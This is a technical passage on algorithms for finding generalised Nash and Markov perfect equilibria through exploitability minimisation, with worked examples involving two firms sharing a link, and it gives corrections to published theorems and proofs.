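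The remedy is to settle for a subset of the equilibria. Assume joint convexity, meaning that all players face the same constraints and that the set $X$ of jointly feasible profiles is convex. Then let $b$ range over all of $X$, whatever $a$ is. A variational equilibrium (VE), also called a normalised equilibrium, is a profile $a$ in $X$ with

$$\max_{b\in X}\psi(a,b)=0 .$$

Every VE is a GNE, because if player $i$ had a profitable feasible deviation $b_i$, the profile $(b_i,a_{-i})$ would lie in $X$ and have positive cumulative regret. *Computing normalized Nash equilibria for generalized Nash games with nonconvex players* (2025) notes that the converse fails in general, and the two-firm example shows this. Neither firm's profit depends on the other's, so the maximum over $X$ is at the split with the highest total profit, which is 1.32 at $(0.6,0.4)$. The split $(0.2,0.8)$ is a GNE with a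 total profit of 1.00, so its exploitability in the variational sense is 0.32. Goktas and Greenwald define a VE by comparing the players one at a time over all of $X$. No split in this example satisfies that definition, but their algorithms minimise the cumulative regret.

At $(0.6,0.4)$ an extra unit of capacity is worth 0.8 to either firm, as required in a variational equilibrium, where all players place the same marginal value on a shared constraint. *On local uniqueness of normalized Nash equilibria* (2022) describes the general version, which fixes the ratios between the players' marginal values and so removes much of the ambiguity.

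Equal prices can select odd behaviour in some games, although they seem natural for two firms on one link. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (2025) gives an example with three cars, where the third car benefits if the first beats the second and can hold the second up. In the normalised solution, the third car does not block the second, even though it would benefit from doing so. An algorithm that minimises the variational exploitability makes this selection implicitly.

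### A penalty that leaves the equilibria in place

Exploitability has corners, as $|x|+|y|$ does in matching pennies. Goktas and Greenwald smooth it by subtracting a penalty for the distance between policies and deviations:

$$\varphi_\alpha(a)=\max_{b\in X}\Big\{\psi(a,b)-\frac{\alpha}{2}\|a-b\|^2\Big\}.$$

In matching pennies, the penalised best deviations near the equilibrium are $b_y=y+x/\alpha$ and $b_x=x-y/\alpha$. Substituting them gives

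$$\varphi_\alpha=\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\alpha},$$

a smooth bowl around the equilibrium.

The entropy bonus of Zeng and colleagues and the occupancy penalty of Kalogiannis and colleagues both shift the equilibrium, so their weights have to shrink as the target accuracy rises. The penalty in $\varphi_\alpha$ can keep a fixed weight. At an equilibrium no deviation has a positive total gain, so the best choice is $b=a$, where the penalty is zero and $\varphi_\alpha=0$. Anywhere else, some deviation has a positive total gain. Moving a small fraction $t$ of the way towards it yields at least $t$ times that gain, because each payoff is concave in the player's own action, while the penalty grows only with $t^2$. So $\varphi_\alpha$ is positive there. Anna von Heusinger and Christian Kanzow proved in 2009 that the zeros of $\varphi_\alpha$ are exactly the variational equilibria for every $\alpha>0$.

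However, the smoothed measure understates the exploitability of policies close to equilibrium. At $x=y=0.1$ with $\alpha=1$, it equals 0.01, while the true exploitability is 0.2. In general, the same argument shows that a small value $\delta$ of $\varphi_\alpha$ guarantees only that the exploitability is at most of order $\sqrt{\alpha\delta}$.

The penalty also does not remove local minima. In both worked games, $\varphi_\alpha$ is simply $\varphi/(1+\alpha)$, so the trap at $(\frac12,1)$ remains.

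Let $\ell$ bound how fast the gradient of the penalised regret changes. The penalty makes the regret strongly concave in $b$, so there is a single best deviation, and it moves at most $\ell/\alpha$ times as far as the policies do. Goktas and Greenwald deduce that the gradient of $\varphi_\alpha$ changes at a rate of at most

$$L=\ell+\frac{\ell^2}{\alpha}.$$

A weak penalty thus leaves a sharply curved objective and forces the policies to take small steps.

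### EDA and ADA

Their first algorithm, extragradient descent-ascent (EDA), does without both the penalty and the separation of speeds. Policies and deviations follow the extragradient rule together, with the same step size $\eta<1/\ell$. If $\psi$ is convex in $a$, the exploitability of the averaged policies after $T$ steps is at most $d\ell/T$, where $d$ is the largest squared distance from the starting point to any point in the feasible set. This rate is the best possible in general, even for zero-sum games. The proof bounds the gap

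$$\max_b\psi(\bar a,b)-\min_a\psi(a,\bar b)$$

at the averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. The minimum is at most $\psi(\bar b,\bar b)=0$, so the first term, which is the exploitability, is no larger than the gap.

Convexity in $a$ is the restrictive condition. It holds in two-player zero-sum games whose payoff is convex in one player's action and concave in the other's, and in Cournot markets, where firms choose quantities and share one price. In a two-player game with bilinear payoffs and no other terms, it holds only if the game is zero-sum. It also fails in the first worked game, because $\frac12x^2+\frac12y^2-4xy$ curves downwards along $x=y$, even though $\varphi$ is convex. EDA diverges there. At equal speeds, the matrix for the sums has the double eigenvalue 1, so each extragradient step multiplies the error by $1+\eta+\eta^2$ in the long run. The deviations therefore have to be faster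 in this game, even with a trial step.

The second algorithm, augmented descent-ascent (ADA), handles payoffs whose regret is not convex in $a$. It repeats two moves:

1. All policies take one step down the penalised regret, $a\leftarrow\mathcal P_X\big(a-\eta_a(\nabla_a\psi(a,b)-\alpha(a-b))\big)$.
2. The deviations restart from zero and take many steps up it, $b\leftarrow\mathcal P_X\big(b+\eta_b(\nabla_b\psi(a,b)+\alpha(a-b))\big)$.

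The deviations use step size $\eta_b=1/\ell$, and the policies need a step size $\eta_a<2/L$. The published theorem reverses this inequality, but its bound contains the factor $1/(1/\eta_a-L/2)$, which is positive only when $\eta_a<2/L$. Each descent step lowers $\varphi_\alpha$ by $(1/\eta_a-L/2)$ times the squared length of the projected step, up to an error from the imperfect deviations. Since $\varphi_\alpha$ cannot fall below zero, the smallest squared step length over $T_a$ rounds is at most of order $1/T_a$ plus that error. Bringing it below $\epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon$ rounds, each with $\log(1/\epsilon)$ inner steps.

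Lin and colleagues measure the gradient's length rather than its square. By that measure, this bound is $\epsilon^{-2}\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps, compared with $\epsilon^{-6}$ for a payoff that is only concave in the fast variable. The penalty makes the payoff strongly concave in that variable, which is the easier case. The guarantee is that the best iterate is an approximate stationary point of $\varphi_\alpha$.

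The inner loop also needs more steps than the published formula allows. The proof starts from an error that is multiplied by $1-\alpha/\ell$ at each step, but then uses $\alpha/\ell$ instead. With $\ell/\alpha=10$, reducing the deviations' distance from their best values a thousandfold takes 131 steps instead of the 6 that the formula gives. The number of steps still depends on $\epsilon$ in the same way.

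ADA does better when $\varphi_\alpha$ satisfies a projected version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with constant $\mu$, so that small steps imply a small remaining $\varphi_\alpha$. Each round then multiplies $\varphi_\alpha$ by

$$1-2\mu\Big(\frac1{\eta_a}-\frac L2\Big),$$

up to the inner loop's error, and the last iterate approaches a variational equilibrium in about $\log(1/\epsilon)^2$ steps in total. Here too the published range for $\eta_a$ is a misprint. The factor lies between 0 and 1 only if $1/\eta_a$ is between $L/2$ and $L/2+1/(2\mu)$. The first worked game meets the inequality, since its $\varphi_\alpha$ is a strongly convex quadratic. The second does not, because at $(\frac12,1)$ the step is zero and $\varphi_\alpha$ is positive.

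Both algorithms project onto $X$ at every step. The projection has a closed-form solution for a ball or a single linear constraint, but *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) notes that nonlinear shared constraints can make each projection a separate optimisation problem.

Marrinan and colleagues prove similar results for ordinary games with fixed action sets when payoffs are expectations that the players can only estimate from samples. They compute each deviation with a short run of stochastic gradient steps and average a batch of samples for each policy step. With a constant step size, an iterate picked at random is stationary to within $\epsilon$ in expectation after order $\epsilon^{-2}$ policy steps and $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore requires 16 times as many samples.

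### Experiments against a penalty method

Goktas and Greenwald compared their algorithms with AMPQP, the accelerated mirror-prox quadratic penalty method of Jordan and colleagues. AMPQP replaces the shared constraints with a quadratic penalty for breaking them and solves a sequence of penalised problems. A game is monotone when the players' combined gradients behave like the gradient of a concave function. For monotone games with linear shared constraints, AMPQP reaches an $\epsilon$-solution in about $\epsilon^{-1}$ gradient evaluations, or about $\epsilon^{-1/2}$ if the game is strongly monotone.

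In monotone games with one linear shared constraint, all three methods reached a GNE. ADA was the fastest and EDA the slowest, and both found different equilibria from AMPQP. Exploitability rose before it fell. The comparison somewhat favours ADA, because each method produced 50 iterates but ADA took 50 ascent steps per iterate, or 2,500 per run, against 100 for EDA. Results were similar in zero-sum bilinear games, with ADA slightly ahead and the other two about level.

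The harder test used two-player general-sum games with payoffs $a_1^\top Q_1a_2$ and $a_1^\top Q_2a_2$ and the shared constraint $\|a\|\le1$. No theorem guarantees convergence to equilibrium in these games. AMPQP failed to converge in 93 of 100 runs, often coming close to an equilibrium without settling there. EDA and ADA also failed from many starting points, so Goktas and Greenwald restarted them from new random points until they succeeded, which took an average of 11 restarts for EDA and 10 for ADA.

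If the restarts were independent and the averages cover all games, a single run of either method succeeded roughly one time in eleven or twelve, hardly better than AMPQP's 7 in 100. Restarting is still sensible, because the user can see from the exploitability whether a run has failed. A run that stops at a positive value has stopped at a trap like the one at $(\frac12,1)$, and that value bounds how much any player could gain by deviating.

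### Exact and learned best responses

As the learning-rate ratio grows without bound, the deviations become exact best responses. Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019) studied this limit for two-player zero-sum games in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*. In each iteration, their method computes the opponent's best response to each player's policy, and each player then takes a gradient step against that best response.

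In matching pennies, Column's update becomes $x\leftarrow x-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(x)$. With a step of 0.1, $x$ goes from 0.35 to 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, and then alternates between $-0.05$ and 0.05. The cycle that remains under two-timescale learning has shrunk to the length of one step, and decreasing step sizes remove it.

Lockhart and colleagues show that the gradient against any best response is a generalised gradient of the player's worst-case payoff, even at a corner where there are several best responses. In general, this guarantees only a local optimum in Markov games, but it guarantees an equilibrium if each policy is a table of probabilities and all policies reach every state with positive probability.

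Their other setting is games with hidden information, such as poker, where a player cannot tell apart situations that differ only in the opponent's cards. The original version of the paper claimed convergence for updates based on ordinary action values. A later correction withdrew the claim because the regret bound contains a term that grows linearly in the number of iterations $T$. Ordinary action values are divided by the probability that the opponent's play reaches a situation, which can be zero when the opponent best-responds.

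Counterfactual values, which weight outcomes by that probability without dividing by it, avoid the problem. With them, the best policy in a run has an exploitability of order $1/\sqrt T$. Finding that policy takes no extra computation, because the algorithm already computes a best response to every iterate.

Lockhart and colleagues tested the method on four small games: two simplified forms of poker, a dice-bidding game and a card-bidding game. They used softmax policies with counterfactual values, a version for which they have no finite-time bound. With tabular policies, this version converged about as fast as the standard methods, fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimisation, whose guarantees cover only averaged policies. Neural-network policies were more erratic but ended with lower exploitability than any of the tabular methods in two of the games. The neural-network results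 are the best from a sweep over network sizes and learning rates, and each step evaluated every state, which is impossible in large games.

Improving against a best-responding opponent is exploitability descent only in zero-sum games. In the first worked game, the first player's gradient against a best-responding opponent points away from the equilibrium, which is why gradient play with a very fast second player fails there. The gradient of exploitability also includes the effect of $x$ on the other player's regret, and this term moves the players back towards the equilibrium.

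Computing an exact best response takes too much computation in large games. *Game Theoretic Optimization via Gradient-based Nikaido-Isoda Function* (2019) replaces each best response with a single gradient step of size $\eta$ from the current policy. In both worked games, the resulting objective is $\eta(2-\eta)$ times the exploitability, so it has the same minima and the same trap.

*ApproxED* (2023) instead trains the best responses and the policies at the same time. It uses either a function that predicts a best response from all players' policies or several candidate responses for each player. Matching pennies shows why either could help. Row's best response jumps from $-1$ to $1$ when $x$ crosses zero, and a single vector of deviation parameters has to move from one to the other while the policies keep changing. A function of $x$ can represent the jump directly, and with two candidates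 at $-1$ and $1$, the larger of their gains already equals the gain from a best response.

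## Markov games in which players limit one another's actions

The two firms in the earlier example shared a link only once. If they share it every day, what they send today can change how much they can send tomorrow. *Infinite Horizon Markov Economies* (Goktas, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such situations by combining pseudo-games with Markov games. It uses them mainly to model economies in which prices and budgets limit what consumers can buy. To find equilibria, it extends the deviation design from the previous section to these games.

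### Markov pseudo-games

A Markov pseudo-game is a Markov game in which player $i$'s available actions in state $s$ form a set $X_i(s,a_{-i})$ that depends on the other players' actions $a_{-i}$. As before, there are rewards $r_i(s,a)$, transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a starting distribution $\mu$. Actions are vectors of real numbers, and policies are deterministic, so $\pi_i(s)$ is a single action. This includes games with finitely many actions, because a vector of probabilities over them can serve as the action.

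Suppose the link has capacity 1 on a normal day and 0.5 on the day after a fault. The day after a reduced-capacity day is always normal, and a fault occurs on a normal day with probability 0.2 times the total traffic. The firms' daily profits are $a_1(2-a_1)$ and $a_2(1.6-a_2)$, as before, and $\gamma=0.9$.

A profile $\pi^*$ is a generalised Markov perfect equilibrium (GMPE) if it is feasible and

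$$v_i^{\pi^*}(s)\;\ge\;v_i^{(\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i})}(s)$$

for every player $i$, every state $s$ and every policy $\pi_i$ that is feasible against $\pi^*_{-i}$. Here $v_i^\pi(s)$ is player $i$'s expected discounted total from state $s$. A generalised Nash equilibrium (GNE) has to satisfy this only on average over the starting distribution.

Let the firms send $(0.6,0.4)$ on normal days and $(0.3,0.2)$ on reduced days. The first firm's total is then 7.90 starting from a normal day and 7.62 starting from a reduced one. On a normal day, the firm would gain 0.80 per unit at the margin from extra traffic and lose 0.05 per unit through the higher risk of a fault, so it would send more if the capacity allowed. The same is true of the second firm, and of both firms on reduced days, so the profile is a GMPE.

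Suppose faults never happen and play always starts on a normal day. The firms' plans for reduced days then affect nobody's payoff, so both firms could plan to send nothing on those days and still be in a GNE. The profile would not be a GMPE, because either firm could do better if play started on a reduced day.

### When an equilibrium exists

Goktas and colleagues prove that a GMPE exists under these conditions:

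- Each player's whole action set is convex, and the feasible part $X_i(s,a_{-i})$ is non-empty, convex and compact.
- The feasible set changes continuously as the other players' actions change.
- For every policy profile $\pi$, the action value $q_i^\pi(s,a)$ is continuous and concave in player $i$'s own action. This is player $i$'s expected total if the players choose $a$ now and follow $\pi$ afterwards.
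- The policies come from a non-empty, compact and convex class that is closed under policy improvement. For each profile in the class, the class also contains one that takes a best feasible action in every state, judged by the first profile's action values.

The proof considers one step of play at a time. For a given profile, it takes the feasible actions that maximise each player's action value in each state. Concavity makes each of these sets convex, and continuity ensures that limits of maximising actions are still maximising as profiles converge. Ky Fan's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to set-valued maps, then yields a profile in which every action is a best action given that profile's values. No player can gain by changing one action once. Unrolling a longer deviation step by step shows that a player cannot gain from it either, even if it depends on the whole history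 of play.

The theorem includes Fink and Takahashi's result for finite games as a special case, since the action value there is linear in a player's own probabilities. For games with continuous actions, it also shows that the equilibrium policies can be deterministic.

The concavity condition restricts the transitions as well as the rewards. It must hold for every profile, including profiles under which a firm earns more on reduced days than on normal ones. In the example, the risk of a fault is linear in traffic, so the future part of each firm's action value is linear whichever kind of day is worth more. If the risk curved sharply in traffic, the future part would be convex for some profiles, and the concavity of the daily profit might not offset it.

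The class of all stationary policies meets the last condition when there are finitely many states, but with a continuum of states it is too large to be compact in the usual sense, so a modeller has to find a smaller class. Policies that change at a bounded rate between states form a compact class, but the best action may change faster than the bound allows.

### Policies and deviations as functions

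Let $\Psi(\pi,\pi')$ be the cumulative regret from the starting distribution. The exploitability $\varphi(\pi)$ is then its maximum over deviations $\pi'$ that are feasible against $\pi$. Minimising $\varphi$ directly is difficult because the policies must be feasible against one another and the set of allowed deviations changes with the policies, as in one-shot pseudo-games. Goktas and Greenwald handled the changing set by seeking only variational equilibria.

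Goktas and colleagues remove both difficulties by choosing suitable functions. The policies are $\pi(s;\omega)$, built so that the joint action is feasible for every value of the parameters $\omega$. The deviations are $\rho(s,a;\sigma)$, which take the policies' actions $a$ as an input and return for each player an alternative that is feasible against them, again for every value of $\sigma$. The problem becomes

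$$\min_\omega\max_\sigma\;\Psi(\omega,\sigma)=\sum_i\Big[u_i\big(\rho_i(\cdot,\pi(\cdot;\omega);\sigma),\,\pi_{-i}(\cdot;\omega)\big)-u_i\big(\pi(\cdot;\omega)\big)\Big],$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected total from the starting distribution. The two parameter sets no longer constrain each other, so gradient descent-ascent (GDA) applies. If the class of functions $\rho$ is unrestricted, nothing is lost, because any feasible deviation policy is a function $\rho$ that returns the right action when its input is $\pi(s;\omega)$.

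On a normal day the firms can use shares of the remaining capacity:

$$a_1=\omega_1,\quad a_2=\omega_2(1-a_1),\qquad b_1=\sigma_1(1-a_2),\quad b_2=\sigma_2(1-a_1),$$

with all four parameters between 0 and 1. A fixed deviation of 0.7 for the first firm would stop being feasible as soon as the second firm sent more than 0.3. A share of 1 stays feasible whatever the second firm sends.

For more complicated games, the general construction sorts the players into groups, ordered so that each group's constraints involve only its own actions and those of earlier groups. A neural network outputs raw actions, and the construction projects each group's actions onto its feasible set in that order. Deviations need no ordering, because each player's alternative action only has to be feasible given the others' current actions.

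Ignoring faults, and counting one day's profit, the exploitability of the two firms has a simple form when the first firm sends at least 0.2:

$$\varphi=1.6\,(1-a_1-a_2)=1.6\,(1-\omega_1)(1-\omega_2).$$

This is 1.6 times the unused capacity, so it is zero exactly at the splits that fill the link, which are the GNEs. The variational measure of the previous section was 0.32 at the equilibrium $(0.2,0.8)$ because it allowed joint deviations in which one firm takes capacity that the other gives up.

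### The algorithm

Starting from some $\omega_0$ and $\sigma_0$, each step $t$ of the algorithm does the following:

1. It samples one run of play in which every player follows $\pi(\cdot;\omega_t)$.
2. For each player $i$, it samples another run in which player $i$ follows its deviation and the others keep to their policies. With $n$ players this makes $n+1$ runs.
3. It differentiates the estimated cumulative regret with respect to $\omega$ and $\sigma$, both at the current parameters, and calls the results $\hat G_\omega$ and $\hat G_\sigma$.
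4. It sets $\omega_{t+1}=\omega_t-\eta_\omega\hat G_\omega$.
5. It sets $\sigma_{t+1}=\sigma_t+\eta_\sigma\hat G_\sigma$.

The second step needs separate runs because a deviation changes which states come later. If the first firm sends more today, it faces more reduced days than it would under the current policies.

REINFORCE does not apply here, because deterministic policies have no action probabilities to adjust. The derivative has to pass through the actions themselves. For a run $s_0,s_1,\dots$ with actions $a_t=\pi(s_t;\omega)$,

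$$\nabla_\omega u_i=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(\nabla_\omega r_i(s_t,a_t)+r_i(s_t,a_t)\sum_{k<t}\nabla_\omega\log p(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k)\Big)\Big].$$

The first term is the direct effect of the actions on rewards, and the second is their effect on which states the game reaches. On a normal day with the link full, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to either firm's traffic is 1 if a fault follows and $-0.25$ if none does. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, these average to zero, so the second term contributes only through the difference in later rewards between the two cases.

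The algorithm therefore needs a differentiable simulator, which returns derivatives of the rewards and the transition probabilities along each run. Like the methods for one-shot games, it computes equilibria of a known model.

Goktas and colleagues' printed estimator multiplies each reward by the probability of the sampled run. Sampling already accounts for that probability, so the formula counts it twice. For example, two starting states with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 would get weights of 0.81 and 0.01. The formula above avoids this double counting, which would violate the convergence proof's assumption that gradient estimates are unbiased.

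Here is one step for the two firms without faults, where the gradients are exact. Suppose the firms send $(0.5,0.3)$, so $\omega=(0.5,0.6)$, and the deviation shares start at $\sigma=(0.5,0.5)$, which gives deviations $b=(0.35,0.25)$. The gradient with respect to $\sigma$ is $(0.91,0.55)$, and an ascent step of size 0.5 moves the shares to $(0.955,0.775)$. The gradient with respect to $\omega$ is $(-0.56,-0.825)$, and a descent step of size 0.01 moves the policies to $(0.506,0.608)$. Total traffic rises from 0.800 to 0.806.

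Once the deviations have caught up, both shares are 1, and the derivative of the regret with respect to the second firm's traffic is $-1.6$. Of this, $-1.0$ comes from the profit the second firm is forgoing. The other $-0.6$ arises because more traffic from the second firm leaves the first firm less room to deviate, which happens only because $\rho$ takes the policies' actions as an input.

The policies then follow the slope of $1.6(1-\omega_1)(1-\omega_2)$ until the link is full. With small steps and fast deviations, a run from $(0.5,0.3)$ stops at $(0.7,0.3)$, and a run from $(0.3,0.2)$ stops at $(1,0)$, where the second firm sends nothing. Both are GNEs, but neither is the variational equilibrium $(0.6,0.4)$. The equilibrium the method finds depends on the starting point and on the parameterisation, which here lets the first firm claim capacity before the second.

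### What the theorem guarantees

Let $\ell$ bound how fast the gradient of $\Psi$ changes. Fix a tolerance $\delta$ and set $\varepsilon=\delta/C$, where $C$ is the largest value of a best-response mismatch coefficient defined below. The main theorem then states that, with suitable step sizes, there is an iterate $\omega_k$ among the first $T$ and a point $\omega^*$ near it with

$$\|\omega_k-\omega^*\|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2\ell},\qquad \min_{h\in\partial\varphi(\omega^*)}\|h\|\le\varepsilon .$$

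Here $\partial\varphi$ is the set of generalised slopes, which at a smooth point contains only the gradient. The number of steps $T$ is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/(1-\gamma)$, the smoothness constants, the size of the parameter sets and a second mismatch coefficient. If the exploitability measured from some other starting distribution is differentiable at $\omega^*$, the theorem also bounds its gradient there by $\delta$.

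The proof reuses the minimax theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues. That theorem assumes gradient domination on both sides, but the slow side's condition is needed only to turn a nearly stationary point into a nearly optimal one. Without that condition, the rest of the proof still bounds the average size of the Moreau envelope's gradient over the run, so at least one iterate meets the bound. The bound holds in expectation because the gradients are noisy.

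Two details of the published theorem need correcting. The radius around $\omega_k$ appears with the bound on the slope of $\Psi$ in place of $\ell$. The lemma behind it, in Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, uses $\ell$. The more serious slip is that the detailed statement swaps the step sizes. It gives the policies a step of order $\varepsilon^4$ and the deviations one of order $\varepsilon^8$, whereas the minimax theorem requires

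$$\eta_\omega\asymp\varepsilon^8,\qquad\eta_\sigma\asymp\varepsilon^4 .$$

In the general-sum game of the previous section, the policies converge only if the deviations learn more than three times as fast. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the printed step sizes would make the deviations learn 10,000 times more slowly than the policies, and the policies would diverge. With the correct step sizes and every other constant set to one, a run takes about $10^{10}$ steps.

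The $\varepsilon$ in the theorem bounds a slope, not what any player could gain, so the theorem does not guarantee an $\varepsilon$-GNE. It provides an approximate version of a condition that equilibria satisfy but that other points can satisfy too. For example, the earlier game with a trap at $(\tfrac12,1)$ meets all the theorem's assumptions once its two variables have bounded ranges, yet a run there can end at a point where the gradient is exactly zero and either player can still gain $\tfrac18$. Goktas and colleagues call the theorem's conclusion "relatively weak".

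In a two-player zero-sum game without shared constraints, the same guarantee of a nearly stationary point also gives an approximate equilibrium if the policies are tables of probabilities and play can start in every state. This follows from gradient domination.

An exact equilibrium at the edge of the parameter set can also fail the theorem's test as printed. At the two firms' equilibrium $(0.6,0.4)$, $\omega=(0.6,1)$ and the gradient of the exploitability is $(0,-0.64)$, so the test fails for small $\varepsilon$. Gradient descent would raise $\omega_2$, but $\omega_2$ is already at its upper limit. The test is most naturally read as counting only slopes in directions the parameters can move. The algorithm also has to project the parameters back onto their bounded sets after each step, which the published pseudocode leaves out.

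### What the assumptions contribute

| Assumption | Requirement | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible parameterisation | Every $\omega$ gives jointly feasible actions, and every $\sigma$ gives feasible deviations | Lets GDA treat $\omega$ and $\sigma$ as free of each other |
| Convexity and concavity of the game | The first three conditions of the existence theorem | Ensures that one-step best actions behave well |
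| Smoothness | Bounded parameter sets; policies, rewards and transitions twice differentiable | Keeps the deviations' problem from changing much when the policies take a small step |
| Closure | Some $\sigma$ gives every player a best one-step action in all states at once | Rules out false best responses |
| Concavity in $\sigma$ | Action values are concave in the deviation parameters | Rules out local maxima in the one-step problem |
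| Bounded mismatch | Play starts often enough in the states that matter | Turns a small gradient into a small loss for the deviations |

Closure and concavity come from Bhandari and Russo (2019), *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, which studies when single-player policy gradient has no suboptimal stationary points. The policy gradient equals the gradient of a one-step problem, in which the player optimises its current action and follows its old policy afterwards. If the one-step problem has no suboptimal stationary points, a zero gradient means that no policy in the class improves on the current one for a single step. If the class is also closed under policy improvement, no policy outside the class gives a one-step improvement either, so the current policy is optimal.

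Their counterexample shows why closure matters. An agent can be in a left or a right state and chooses where to be next. Staying left costs 1 per step, staying right is free, and switching costs 2. The agent has a single parameter $\theta$, the probability of choosing right in either state. With $\gamma=0.9$, the expected total cost from the left state is

$$10+19\,\theta-27\,\theta^2 .$$

The best policy, $\theta=1$, is in the class and has a cost of 2. But the cost rises at first as $\theta$ increases from zero, so gradient descent from any $\theta$ below about 0.35 ends at $\theta=0$, with a cost of 10. When the agent nearly always goes left, the best one-step improvement is to stay in whichever state it is in, which the policy cannot do because its single parameter is shared across states.

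If the deviations had this defect, they would settle on a poor alternative and the measured regret would be too low, so the policies could look like an equilibrium when they are not.

The printed closure condition does not exclude this case. It requires a best one-step action judged by the values of the current policies, whereas Bhandari and Russo require closure for the deviations' own values. Suppose the policies choose right with probability at least 0.9 in both states, while the deviation still has the single parameter $\theta$. The best one-step improvement on such policies is to go right everywhere, which $\theta=1$ provides. The printed condition therefore holds, but training the deviation from a small $\theta$ still ends at $\theta=0$, so the theorem needs the stronger condition.

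Concavity in $\sigma$ holds when the deviations are tables of actions, or shares of capacity as in the example, because the actions are then linear in $\sigma$, which preserves the concavity of the action values. It generally fails for a neural network with hidden layers, so the theorem doesn't cover the networks that Goktas and colleagues train in their economic experiments.

Smoothness is hard to reconcile with binding constraints. Projecting a proposed deviation onto the capacity gives $b_1=\min(\sigma_1,1-a_2)$, which has a corner where the constraint starts to bind. The shares avoid the corner, but some games may have no such smooth alternative. *Generative Adversarial Equilibrium Solvers* (2023), which trains similar networks for one-shot pseudo-games, notes that exploitability in pseudo-games can have unbounded gradients. For example, let a player's payoff be its own action $b$, and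 let the constraint be $b^2\le a_2$. Its best deviation is $\sqrt{a_2}$, whose slope grows without limit as $a_2$ approaches zero. The printed assumption requires $\rho$ to be smooth only in $\sigma$, and $\rho=\sigma\sqrt{a_2}$ meets that requirement. The proof also needs $\rho$ to be smooth in the actions it takes as input, and this $\rho$ is not.

The mismatch assumption serves the same purpose as in two-player games. The theorem compares the starting distribution with the state visitation distribution of an equilibrium profile. However, the deviations must be good responses to every profile the run passes through, so the comparison should use the visitation distributions of the best responses to those profiles. If there are finitely many states and play can start in any of them, both mismatch ratios are at most $1/\mu_{\min}$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest starting probability.

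### From the average to every state

The algorithm measures exploitability averaged over the starting distribution, whereas a GMPE requires that no player can gain by deviating, whatever the starting state. Goktas and colleagues use two lemmas to get from the first to the second, but both are false as stated.

Write $\varphi_s(\omega)$ for the exploitability when play starts in $s$, so that $\varphi(\omega)=\sum_s\mu(s)\varphi_s(\omega)$. The first lemma states that if the gradient of $\varphi$ is zero, then the gradient of $\varphi_s$ is zero for almost every starting state. Its proof uses the inequality

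$$\mathbb E_s\|\nabla\varphi_s\|\;\le\;\big\|\mathbb E_s\nabla\varphi_s\big\|$$

and credits it to Jensen. Jensen's inequality gives the opposite direction. Two vectors that point in opposite ways have a short average, however long each of them is.

The second lemma compares an arbitrary starting distribution $\upsilon$ with $\mu$ through the best-response mismatch coefficient,

$$C_{\rm br}(\pi,\mu,\upsilon)=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_i\max_{\pi_i'}\;\max_s\frac{d_\upsilon^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}(s)}{\mu(s)}\;\max_s\frac{d_\upsilon^{\pi}(s)}{\mu(s)},$$

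where $\pi_i'$ ranges over player $i$'s best responses and $d_\upsilon^\pi$ is the share of discounted time in each state when play starts from $\upsilon$. One ratio covers the visits of a best-responding player and the other covers ordinary play. The lemma states that the gradient of the exploitability from $\upsilon$ is at most $C_{\rm br}$ times the gradient from $\mu$.

In the proof, the gradient is an average of vectors over the states that play visits. The proof then replaces the visits from $\upsilon$ with those from $\mu$, multiplies by the largest ratio between them, and moves that ratio outside the norm. This step is valid for an average of non-negative numbers but not for an average of vectors, because vectors can cancel under one set of weights and not under another. When that happens, no ratio of weights bounds the result.

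A game with one player and two states is enough to check this. Each state is absorbing, so play stays where it starts, and the two starts are equally likely. The rewards are $-(a-1)^2$ in the first state and $-(a+1)^2$ in the second. The policy's actions are

$$\pi(1)=\omega_1,\qquad\pi(2)=\omega_1+k\,\omega_2,$$

for some constant $k>0$. The deviations have a separate parameter for each state, and all sets are bounded intervals large enough to contain the best actions, $1$ and $-1$. Rewards, policies and transitions are smooth, action values are concave, and the deviations can represent the best action in both states at once, so every assumption of the theorem holds. The policy class contains the equilibrium as well, at $\omega=(1,-2/k)$.

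The best deviation earns zero in either state, so the exploitabilities are

$$\varphi_1=\frac{(\omega_1-1)^2}{1-\gamma},\qquad \varphi_2=\frac{(\omega_1+k\omega_2+1)^2}{1-\gamma},\qquad \varphi=\tfrac12(\varphi_1+\varphi_2).$$

At $\omega=0$, lowering the exploitability in the first state requires a larger $\omega_1$, and lowering it in the second requires a smaller one. These effects cancel in the overall gradient, leaving only the derivative with respect to $\omega_2$, which is $k/(1-\gamma)$. The gradient of $\varphi_1$ has length $2/(1-\gamma)$ for every $k$. Play that starts in one state stays there, so the fraction of time it spends in that state is 1, which is twice the state's starting probability. $C_{\rm br}$ is therefore $4/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 400 when $\gamma=0.9$.

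| $k$ | Gradient of $\varphi$ | Lemma's bound for the first state | First state's actual gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4,000 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 4 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The bound fails for every $k$ below 0.005. At $k=0.001$ the point $\omega=0$ is stationary to within 0.01, yet from either start the player could gain 10 by switching to the best action. The last row also contradicts the first lemma, although the policy class there no longer contains the equilibrium. In that row $\omega_1=0$ minimises exploitability over the whole class, and the method would correctly stop there.

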